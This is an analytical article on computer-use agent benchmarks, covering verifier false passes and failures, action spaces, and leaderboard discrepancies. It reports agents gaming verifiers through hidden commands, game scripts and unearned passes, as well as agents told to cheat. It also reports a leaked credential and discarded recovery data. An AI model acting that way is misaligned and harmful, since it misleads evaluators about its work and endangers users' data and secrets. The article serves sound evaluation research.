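Before accepting a task, XLANG Lab had a coding agent write tests for the scoring program. Two people then completed the task independently, and several leading agents attempted it. When these trials revealed a problem, the team revised the task or its checks, and removed tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous.

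Reviewers looked for false passes by searching for ways to earn points without doing what the user had asked, such as altering a project file or the browser's stored data. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the verifier checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. Reviewers also looked for false failures, in which a check penalised harmless differences in formatting. If the range of valid answers was limited, they made the comparison more tolerant. Otherwise, they made the instruction more precise or dropped the task.

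*OSWorld 2.0* doesn't report how many errors these audits found or estimate how many remain, but at least one false failure remained. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 asked the user about the missing money, checked the new certificate and submitted the application. It still lost points because of a fault in how the verifier converts values to a standard form.

GPT-5.5 also flagged 46 of its own runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's for a possible mismatch between the task's visible or intended result and what the environment or verifier recorded. People checked these labels, but the category includes expired sessions and missing files, so it isn't a count of false failures. Even so, the numbers are large enough that binary completion may noticeably understate what agents achieved.

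Other runs got full marks in ways that avoided the intended difficulty. In the hotel-booking task with the drifting pop-up, the agent has to select a room and leave the personal details to the user. GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found hidden commands and called them from the user's logged-in session. It then typed the address of the checkout page. The final page showed the right hotel and room, so the verifier gave the run full marks. In a browser game, GPT-5.5 reached the required score by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

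GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with constantly moving screens, apparently including these two, so its 50% completion rate is poor evidence that it can hit a moving target.

### Side effects that don't affect the score

Some tasks also have separate checks for serious side effects, which don't affect either of the two main scores. The eight kinds of check cover leaked passwords or keys, damaged documents, a disk left too full, unsafe background processes, and changes to permissions and security settings.

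In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and publish the code on GitLab, a code-hosting site. It printed a file of passwords and keys and dismissed the file as irrelevant. It then read a program that contained a secret key and published it with the key still in it. The run got full marks for the task but failed the check for leaked credentials. In another run, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

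*OSWorld 2.0* gives no overall failure rate for the eight checks, but it does report a review of all 216 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 runs for two kinds of conduct. GPT-5.5 extracted hidden data from applications in 16 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 14. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45. Opus 4.7's count was higher mainly because it changed the system's settings or software in 35 tasks.

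The actions in these counts vary widely in seriousness. Reading a browser's stored data may do no harm. But in one run, GPT-5.5 issued a command five times to force-close every LibreOffice window. When the program offered to recover the open presentation, GPT-5.5 discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice. On a real computer, that could have destroyed someone's unsaved work. The run received a partial score of 0.75.

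### One action per step or several

All the agents in the original tests worked from screenshots. In the standard setting, the Claude models could make only one tool call per step, so they saw a new screenshot after each action. In the batched setting, they could send several calls before seeing another screenshot. GPT-5.5 always used batches.

With batching, Opus 4.7's binary completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. It made 597 tool calls per task instead of 318, in half as many steps. But its partial score barely changed, from 49.1% to 48.9%. For Opus 4.8, the partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%, while binary completion rose by only about two points.

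Batching probably helps somewhat, since both models completed more tasks with it, but neither gain is conclusive. If results vary between reruns as much as they did on the programming tasks Liu and Han studied, two runs with the same settings could easily differ by 7 points. Repeating the test would be expensive, since a full batched run of Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800.

Batching matters much more when steps are scarce. Snorkel AI, which supported the project, lists results for three step budgets on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard:

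| Step budget | Opus 4.7, one action per step: binary | Opus 4.7: partial | GPT-5.5, batched: binary | GPT-5.5: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% | 13% | 46.7% |
| 300 | 13% | 39.8% | 13% | 49.5% |
| 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 13% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task even with the highest step limit, so the lower limits affected it very little. Much of its large apparent lead over Opus 4.7 at 150 steps comes from how many actions each model could fit into a step.

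### Code or clicks

Although the benchmark is meant to test the use of graphical interfaces, agents can open a terminal and write code. Annotators sorted each run by the approach the agent mainly used:

| Main approach, out of 108 runs | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, files or programming interfaces | 77 | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| Visible interface | 5 | 29 | 15 | 12 |
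| Both | 22 | 51 | 67 | 36 |
| Repeated retries without a settled approach | 3 | 13 | 8 | 46 |

(One GPT-5.5 run didn't fit any of these categories.)

GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in 71% of its runs and on the visible interface in fewer than 5%. Its score therefore reflects its ability to change files and data much more than its ability to use menus and buttons. Opus 4.7 combined the two approaches most often. Even in the expense claim, where it mostly used the websites as a person would, it wrote a script to make the attachments.

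The two approaches led to different mistakes in the purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a late approval for one of the purchases. These runs don't show which approach works better, because the models also differ in other ways. The studies in the next section are a better test because they give the same model the same tasks with different actions.

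### Latest scores

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score. The leaderboard had no entries for Anthropic's Fable models or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the main evidence for those models is the companies' own figures.

| Model | Source and task set | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
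| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, August tasks | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline August tasks | Not given | 72.6% |

Opus 5's leading entry, at 44.33%, may leave out 11 of the 108 tasks. No whole number of passes out of 108 gives that figure, but 43 out of 97 does. If Opus 5 failed all 11 missing tasks, its completion rate would be 39.8%. A second Opus 5 entry, also at maximum effort with batching, has 31.4% binary completion and a 68.3% partial score. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference between the entries, which is probably too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Both are above June's best result of 20.6%, but they imply very different amounts of improvement.

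The Fable 5.1 figures are Anthropic's, as reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026). Anthropic used task files from August that differ from earlier ones, and it gave a zero wherever the model's safeguards intervened. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading. XLANG Lab fixes the tasks, websites and software in each official release, and considers results comparable only within the same release.

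OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI calls it only a score in the main text of the announcement and names the metric in the results table. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* repeated the number without saying what it measured.

Even partial scores for the same model differ between sources. Opus 5 scores 77.7% in its leading entry on Snorkel AI's board, 75.4% in Anthropic's results, 70.6% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) and 70.2% in OpenAI's comparison. Yutori lists only partial scores, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page also ranks models by them, but Epoch AI charts binary completion. The same model can therefore appear with about 78% on one site and 44% on another.

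News reports can present a partial score as a completion rate. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported that Sai, an agent made by Simular, had a 73% success rate and could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help. But the 73% is probably a partial score, because the article compares it with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to that model's partial score and more than twice its completion rate. In one of its entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 had almost the same partial score, 73.1%, and completed 33.3% of the tasks.

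## The same tasks done by clicking, by code and by tool calls

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be done with only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. Some of the terminal tasks specify the command line, such as one to force-quit a frozen word processor. Others allow either method. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension from a file through the menus or by typing `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`.

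Two agents with the same OSWorld score may have completed the tasks in very different ways. Several studies have tried to measure how much the method matters by keeping the tasks the same and changing the action space. Adding code or tools to clicking usually raises the score, but the gain ranges from about 1 point to more than 30, depending on the tasks, the model and what the code is allowed to do.

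### One spreadsheet, two routes

In one of Epoch AI's examples, the agent has to fill every blank cell in B1:E30 of an open LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet with the value above it. The range has 120 cells.

An agent that clicks has to find the first gap in the screenshot, drag from the filled cell above it to the last blank cell, and press Ctrl+D to copy the value down. It repeats this for every gap, scrolls if the lower rows are off the screen, and saves the file. Filling 20 gaps takes about 40 actions before saving. If the agent drags one row too far, it overwrites a real value.

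An agent that writes code needs to know which file is open. It can then load the sheet as `ws` with the Python library openpyxl and run four lines:

```
for col in "BCDE":
    for row in range(2, 31):
        if ws[f"{col}{row}"].value is None:
            ws[f"{col}{row}"] = ws[f"{col}{row-1}"].value
```

The loop starts at row 2 because row 1 has nothing above it. It works downwards, so in a gap of several cells, each cell after the first copies the value the loop has just written above it. The agent then saves the workbook.

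Using the script also carries a risk, because the open window still shows the old sheet. If the agent later saves from that window, it can undo the script's changes. Li and colleagues describe a similar accident in a WeaveBench run. GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document's underlying file, but the word processor still displayed the earlier text. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the corrected file with an old version.

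OSWorld's verifier checks only the result, so an agent can pass by clicking or by running a script. A pass by clicking is evidence that the agent can read a grid and drag accurately, and a pass by script that it can identify a file and write a loop. The same script would work on 3,000 rows, but clicking through that many would exceed any normal step budget.

### One model with different actions

Four studies let the same model attempt the same tasks with different actions. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave a WebArena agent access to the sites' APIs, which let programs exchange data with a site. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 ready-made tools to OSWorld. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen control with application commands on 440 desktop tasks. Li and colleagues tested different actions on WeaveBench and reran OSWorld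 with an agent that never saw the screen.

| Study and tasks | Model | Screen only | Code, commands or APIs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebArena | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Jia and colleagues, OSWorld, 15 steps | OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | Not tested | 20.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, OSWorld, 50 steps | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | Not tested | 43.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 desktop tasks | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Not tested |
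| Zhou and colleagues, 440 desktop tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, OSWorld | GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 79.1% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, WeaveBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 35.1% |

(The WebArena agent in the "screen only" column read the accessibility tree, not screenshots.)

One WebArena task is to count a user's commits (saved code changes) in a project on the code-hosting site. The browsing agent opened the list of commits, scrolled until it ran out of its 15 steps and answered zero. The agent with access to the site's API requested the whole list as data and counted the matching entries in three lines of Python. The API therefore changed what the agent observed as well as the actions it could take, since it no longer had to find the commits on a long page.

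The benefit depended on what each site's API covered. On the code-hosting site, which has 988 documented API functions, the score rose from 12.8% with browsing to 43.9% with the API. On the shop's back office, the score fell slightly, from 22.0% with browsing to 20.3% with the API, but using both gave 41.2%. One task there is to delete a product's negative reviews, which the API has no function for. The agent that had both used the API to find the product's page and the browser to delete the reviews.

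The forum's API had only 18 functions and didn't allow voting on posts. Song and colleagues added 13 more, modelled on the real Reddit's, and the API agent's score on the forum tasks doubled from 9.4% to 18.9% with the same model. In a sample of 100 tasks from all the sites, half were impossible through the APIs alone.

The 24-point gain from using both methods instead of browsing alone is a poor guide to what current agents would gain, because GPT-4o's browsing score was very low and the best systems now pass more than 70% of WebArena's tasks.

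**Tools on OSWorld.** Jia and colleagues' tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside software. Installing a VS Code extension takes at least four steps through the menus but only one with the right tool. At each step, the agent could call a tool or act on the screen. The team kept both the model and the harness the same and averaged three runs per setting, which makes this the cleanest of the four comparisons.

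Reviewers judged that at least one tool would help with 250 of the 361 tasks. With 15 steps, giving o3 the tools raised its score on those tasks from 8.5% to 25.4%, but only from 7.8% to 9.1% on the other 111, as one would expect if the tools themselves caused the gain.

Claude Sonnet 4, which was much better at using the screen, gained only 3.2 points overall from the tools with 50 steps. If its runs vary about as much as those of Agent S3 on OSWorld, two such averages would usually differ by no more than 2.4 points by chance, so the gain is probably real but small. The tools also narrowed Claude's lead over o3 with 50 steps from 27 points to 18.

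The tools may suit these tasks unusually well. The researchers had o3 write code for every OSWorld task and turned the 72 working solutions into tools. They added 192 existing tools, then removed duplicates and tools that were useful for only one task. A real computer is unlikely to come with tools made from solutions to its user's requests.

Jia and colleagues conclude that models don't use tools enough, because even Claude's "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%. But the low rate mostly reflects failed tasks. The measure counts a task only if the agent both made the expected choice about using a tool and completed the task, so it can't exceed the pass rate, which was 43.3%. When Claude completed a task where a tool would help, it had used one about five times out of six.

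An agent's score also depends on which tools it is shown. The software normally showed only those relevant to the current application. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose from all 158 tools, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

Zhou and colleagues compared agents that use the screen with agents that use application commands, giving both the same instructions, starting states and verifiers. The prompts limited screen agents to screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard, and barred them from shell commands. The prompts required command-line agents to use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application. These agents were allowed to read files in the shell but not to edit them directly or write a script to do the task.

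All three models tested both ways scored far higher on the screen than with commands. The third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 49.1% and 25.2% respectively. The main reason seems to be missing commands. By the researchers' count, the command set could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' individual checks. In one task, the agent has to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the menus, but the commands couldn't reliably create the labels in the saved project, and every command-line agent failed.

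The reverse happened with a four-page diagram in draw.io. Every command-line agent created it by adding pages, shapes and connectors with commands, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

Zhou and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the commands until they covered every check. GPT-5.5's score with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The repairs used the verifiers' own code, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect from such commands. Even so, GPT-5.5's score fell slightly on spreadsheets and stayed at 35.3% on web tasks, so missing commands weren't the only problem.

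When GPT-5.4 worked as a screen agent, telling it exactly which menus to use raised its pass rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although it finished about 20% faster. Not knowing the procedure therefore doesn't explain most of its failures on those tasks.

**OSWorld without a screen.** Li and colleagues found no such disadvantage for the command line. In their rerun of OSWorld, GPT-5.5 passed about as many tasks without seeing the screen as it did with screenshots and a mouse, and it took about half as many steps (14.3 versus 29.0). Their result most likely differs from Zhou and colleagues' because their agent could write any code it liked and control the browser through a programming interface, whereas the command line in Zhou and colleagues' study was a fixed set of commands.

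The 79.1% score, achieved without seeing the screen, is also much higher than Epoch AI's counts would suggest, since its two groups of tasks make up only 45% of OSWorld. Browser control probably explains part of the gap, because it lets an agent fill in web forms without seeing them. The grading also differed, with a GPT-5.5 judge inspecting the machine and accepting any route that achieved what the user wanted, even if OSWorld's own scripts would have rejected the result. People reviewed the judge's reasoning, but neither score is comparable with the official ones.

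The command-line agent passed 15 of the 26 image-editing tasks and the screen agent passed 11, which is surprising because the work seems so visual. In the word processor, the screen agent passed 20 of 23 tasks and the command-line agent passed 18. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

WeaveBench includes only tasks that require both the screen and code. In one task, the agent corrects a faulty circuit design in code and then marks the repaired signal in a waveform viewer. Opus 4.7 passed 40 of the 114 tasks with both kinds of action, but only two with the screen alone and four with the command line alone. The gap shows that the selection worked, but it doesn't show that agents generally need both. The screen-only score was also low partly because screenshots filled the model's context before it finished the tasks.

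For comparison, Li and colleagues cite results from *MCPWorld* (2025), a testbed where most tasks can be done using either the screen or tools. Agents scored 70.7% with the screen, 53.2% with tools and 75.1% with both.

### Comparisons that also change the model

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part system for OSWorld. A planner based on o3 divides up the task. It gives each piece either to a programmer based on o4-mini, which writes Python or shell scripts, or to an operator based on OpenAI's computer-use model, which clicks and types. The programmer alone scored 35.7%, the operator alone 50.7% and the full system 60.8%.

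Removing the programmer removes both a model and a type of action, so the 10-point gain over the operator alone doesn't isolate the effect of code. Changing the planner from o3 to o4-mini had an even larger effect, lowering the full system's score to 43.4%, below that of the operator alone.

On browser, email and media-player tasks, the programmer alone scored 16.2% and the operator alone 58.8%. On office tasks they scored 40.9% and 43.5% separately but 64.8% together, so they must have often succeeded on different tasks or helped each other within a task.

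*OpenComputer* (2026), from which Zhou and colleagues took many of their tasks, compares GPT-5.4 on the screen (75.2%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the command line (67.2%). The command-line agent took half as long, but the models differ, so neither the difference in score nor the difference in time can be attributed to the interface. It is more useful to compare the same command-line agent across the two studies. With Claude Code as its harness, Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.2% under Zhou and colleagues' rules and 67.2% in *OpenComputer*, where it could also write shell and Python scripts. The task sets aren't identical, but the freedom to write scripts probably explains much of that difference.

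On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents on 45 tasks. The tasks were chosen to favour the command line and involve work such as filtering and adding up many items. The command-line agents also used models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used much smaller open models. The result shows that tasks suited to the command line exist, but doesn't measure how common they are.

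Training can also change the comparison. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (9 billion parameters) on 4,923 recorded runs that mix clicks and commands. On OSWorld, it scored 16.8 points higher than with clicking only and took 57% fewer steps. A model that hasn't practised switching between the two may gain less from the same commands.

### What the OSWorld board marks

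The official OSWorld board has columns for some of these differences. "A11y tree" shows whether the agent received an accessibility tree in addition to the screenshot. "Coding action" shows whether it could run code without going through the mouse and keyboard. "Multi-rollout" marks systems that attempt a task several times and choose among the results. The board also distinguishes single models from agentic frameworks, which add planning or other software around a model.

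In Yutori's August copy of the board, the leading entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent (90.2%), has a "yes" for coding, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5 (86.0%), has a "no" in all three columns. The gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the first entry is a framework, the second is a single model, and the board doesn't list the model inside the framework. Both scores come from single runs, and chance could account for nearly the whole gap.

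Entries that share a model are a better guide, though they still differ in their frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which has a coding action. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in several frameworks with a limit of 100 steps:

| Framework with Opus 4.5 | Coding action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-GUI | Yes | 76.3% |
| HIPPO Agent | Yes | 74.5% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | No | 67.1% |
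| Agent S3, one attempt per task | Yes | 66.0% |

Two of the three systems with code score well above the one without, but the third scores slightly below it. The three differ by up to 10 points, so the rest of the framework can matter as much as the coding action.

The accessibility-tree column is less informative. AutoGLM-OS-9B scored 47.3% with the tree in August 2025, and a newer version scored 48.0% without it a month later.

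A column that records which tools were available can't show which skills an agent relied on. An agent marked "no" for coding can still open a terminal window and write code there. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, with no coding tool in its harness, install openpyxl and another Python library to fill in a table of contacts. Agents can also use the shell to work on the screen. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 had a dedicated screenshot tool but took more than twice as many screenshots with a shell command, and it also moved the mouse from the shell. Screen actions made up 34% of its actions when calls were counted by tool, but 63% when they were counted by what they did.

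### Should the route matter?

One view is that any method that gets the right result is legitimate computer use. People who know how to use a terminal do so when it's quicker, and the owner of the spreadsheet cares that the blanks are filled, not how. Shi and colleagues argue that real computer work already combines using the screen for visual work with using commands for precise or repetitive work. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of general computer use. On this view, forbidding code would make a test less realistic and penalise an agent for choosing the better method.

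The other view is that a benchmark of screen use should require the agent to use the screen. *ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for building screen-using agents, points out that the screen gives access to any application, however it is built, while commands work only where someone has provided them. When *OpenComputer* compared the two routes, it had to leave out many of its applications because their tasks couldn't sensibly be done from a terminal. Half of the sampled WebArena tasks couldn't be done through the APIs, even though those sites run on open-source software. *ClawGUI* also objects that users can't watch command-line work or step in when it goes wrong. Its own agent still uses commands where it can, and the screen everywhere else.

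A pass supports a different claim under each view. If any route is allowed, a pass is evidence that the agent can produce the result on a computer with the same files, permissions and installed software as the benchmark's. This is more useful to someone who wants spreadsheets edited on such a machine, but it is little evidence that the agent can use a booking system with no API or a locked-down office computer with no terminal.

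If the agent has to use the screen, a pass is evidence that it could work with such software, at least where the interface is similar. Zhou and colleagues' 59.1% for GPT-5.4 is evidence of this kind, because their rules prohibited the shell. The ordinary OSWorld score is weaker evidence, and so is the *OSWorld 2.0* score of GPT-5.5, which relied mainly on code. However, a screen-only score may underestimate what the same model would get done with all its usual tools.

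A benchmark that lets agents use any method must still define what counts as the result. In one WeaveBench task, Opus 4.7 had to supply three screenshots of a telescope image displayed in the astronomy viewer DS9. The viewer failed to open, so the agent drew the images with a plotting library and gave them the requested file names. The task required pictures of the viewer, and the judge gave the run a zero. The plots might have been acceptable if the user had only wanted to see the data.

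Such cases are hard to judge from the final files alone. Dong and colleagues point out that a strict check of the final state can reject a valid alternative route, while a check of the outcome alone can reward an invalid shortcut. A benchmark meant to test the route therefore has to restrict the available actions or examine the trajectory. If it examines the trajectory, the instruction also has to specify the route, as "use GIMP" does, so that an agent doesn't fail for breaking a rule it was never given.

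## How often the verdict is wrong

Researchers have reviewed recorded verdicts for false failures and false passes, and found enough errors to change how leading agents compare. They have also told agents to cheat to see what verifiers would accept, but these tests don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary runs.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 public records of runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They took 93 from Lù and colleagues' collection of web-agent runs and 57 from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. They drew the records at random but balanced them across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications.

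Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every record as a real failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear. In 74 cases, they disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 cases and 30 others, without seeing the models' labels. Where the two groups disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. The remaining 46 cases kept the label that both models had given.

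| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The figures for single benchmarks are less certain. WorkArena's 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and WebArena's 5 out of 23 with a true rate from 10% to 42%.

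The result also depends on who labels the cases. On the 104 cases that both models and both human groups labelled, the Claude model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, and one human group marked 20.2%. These include every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an audit that relied on text logs alone would make the benchmarks look more reliable than they are.

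Even a correct failure verdict doesn't show which ability the agent lacked. In 36 of the 122 real failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same WorkArena button 27 times, though the page never changed. Only 17 failures came from trouble carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking the wrong control.

The audit's main limitation is that it covered only recorded failures, so it couldn't show whether scores were too high. The 15.3% figure is the share of those failures that were wrongly marked, not the share of successful runs that a verifier rejects. The difference between these two rates grows as agents improve.

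### How errors change a score

Let *a* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes. Let β be the false-failure rate, the share of successful runs that the verifier rejects, and α the false-pass rate, the share of unsuccessful runs that it accepts. The recorded pass rate is then

*r* = *a*(1 − β) + (1 − *a*)α

The first term is the successes that the verifier accepts, and the second is the unsuccessful runs that it passes by mistake. The share of recorded failures that are wrong is

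*a*β / ( *a*β + (1 − *a*)(1 − α) )

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of good runs and never passes a bad one. An agent that completes 30% of the tasks scores 27%, and 4% of its recorded failures are wrong. An agent that completes 90% scores 81%, and 47% of its recorded failures are wrong. The verifier's error rate is the same for both agents, but the stronger agent produces more good runs that can be wrongly rejected and fewer real failures.

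By the same arithmetic, the audit's WebArena result implies a very strict verifier, because the agents were weak. In Lù and colleagues' study, WebArena's own checks passed 25.6% of GPT-4o's runs. If 21.7% of its failures were really successes and all its passes were correct, its true success rate was about 42%, and the checks rejected almost 40% of its good runs. Experts in that study put the success rate at 42.3%, which is close to this estimate, although the 21.7% figure comes from only 23 records of several agents.

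Fixing overly strict checks matters most near the top of a leaderboard. Removing the 10% error adds 3 points to the weaker agent's score and 9 points to the stronger one's. It also makes the leading agents easier to tell apart. An agent that completes 95% of the tasks fails half as often as one that completes 90%. With the faulty verifier, they score 85.5% and 81%, so the better agent seems to fail only about a quarter less often.

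In Cui and colleagues' review, OSWorld's checking scripts rejected about 14% of an agent's successful runs. If an agent completed 95% of the tasks and the scripts rejected the same share of its successes, about 73% of its recorded failures would actually be successes. Developers who studied those failures to improve the agent would mostly be looking at faults in the checks.

False passes raise weak agents' scores the most. If a verifier passes 10% of failed runs and rejects no successful ones, an agent that completes 30% of the tasks gains 7 percentage points, while one that completes 90% gains 1.

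α and β are fixed in these calculations, but they vary between agents, as the OSWorld scores suggest. Error rates measured on one agent are therefore only a rough guide to how much to correct another agent's score.

### Defects in official verifiers

Another way to find errors is to give a verifier work of known quality. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official verifiers of several benchmarks this way. They were building a system that writes verifiers automatically and first needed reliable verdicts to compare its output with.

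An audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in which agents use real software through screens and terminals, covered the grading programs for 82 public tasks, about 43,000 lines of code. A language model read the programs and reported 723 possible defects. A second model then tried to refute these reports and failed to refute 158 of them.

The team turned 70 of the surviving reports into test solutions and ran them through the real grading programs. The results matched the predictions in 36 cases and didn't in 2, and one test failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the team's machines. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks, about a third. The count rises to 62 tasks if it includes defects that survived review but lacked a successful test.

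Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 describe flaws that would make the verifier accept too much, and 29 describe flaws that would make it too strict. One lenient grading program for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. An overly strict program gives a zero for standard commands to a job scheduler.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Terminal-Bench 4.0 by damaging the reference solutions' output in simple ways, such as changing a number or deleting a record. On six tasks, the tests accepted output that no longer met the task's requirements. The published summary reports this as 6 of 66 tasks, but the team could test only 33 because the others didn't run properly in its environment. The rate among tested tasks was 18%.

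These figures count tasks with a known weakness, not false passes. As with OSWorld's zoom check, a defect affects a score only if an agent makes the mistake that the verifier misses.

Model judges and checking programs written by models can also be wrong. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses a single model to judge all 500 tasks. When the researchers gave it the same answers twice, its verdict changed on 72 of them. Checking programs written by models tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Zhang and colleagues' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

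Models may be more useful for finding faults before a benchmark's release. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instruction, reference solution, checks and software environment. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had gone through several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them all. In one task, the instruction named one data file while the reference solution read another. A similar audit of 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15, although people still have to decide which of the reported defects are real.

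### What verifiers accept from agents told to cheat

Some weaknesses in success checks let an agent pass without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models attempted 1,860 terminal tasks with instructions to cheat but no access to the verifiers' code. They cheated successfully on 409 tasks (22%), according to a model judge whose verdicts people audited. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found a way to cheat on 47 of the 89 tasks.

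Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues report in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) that BenchJack, an automated auditor built by Berkeley researchers, earned almost full marks on nine of ten widely used benchmarks without doing the tasks.

Such tests measure what a verifier permits. They show that a high score alone isn't proof of ability, and maintainers can use them to find what to repair. But because the agents were instructed to cheat, the tests don't show whether any published score includes passes of this kind. Researchers have to examine passes from ordinary runs to find that out.

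### Unearned passes in ordinary runs

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 recorded passes on five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Agents' Last Exam. The runs came from evaluations stored by Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks.

A program first scanned each trajectory for signs of a shortcut, such as a visit to an outside website that might hold the solution. A model judge then labelled the pass as legitimate or unearned, and a second judge looked for evidence against that label. If the two judges disagreed, another model decided. A pass counted as legitimate unless there was evidence that it was unearned.

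The paper also defines a stricter category, violations. A pass counts as a violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task and that doing so affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. In the other unearned passes, the verifier accepted inadequate work, but there is no clear evidence of cheating.

The table combines both categories and counts each task once.

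| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1: recorded passes (of 89) | Unearned | Agents' Last Exam: recorded passes (of 99) | Unearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 4 | Not reviewed | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 4 | Not reviewed | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83 | 2 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 3 | Not reviewed | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 11 | 32 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 0 | 31 | 2 |

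On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 28 of the 559 passes (5%) were unearned. If the 64 recorded failures were all graded correctly, 92 runs didn't earn a pass, and the benchmark passed 30% of them.

Removing the unearned passes also changes some comparisons between models. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded ten more passes than the newer GPT-6 Astra, but without the unearned ones, Sol has 71 and Astra has 72. On Agents' Last Exam, all four models recorded between 30 and 32 passes, but after the same correction, Fable 5 has 19 and GPT-6 Astra has 29.

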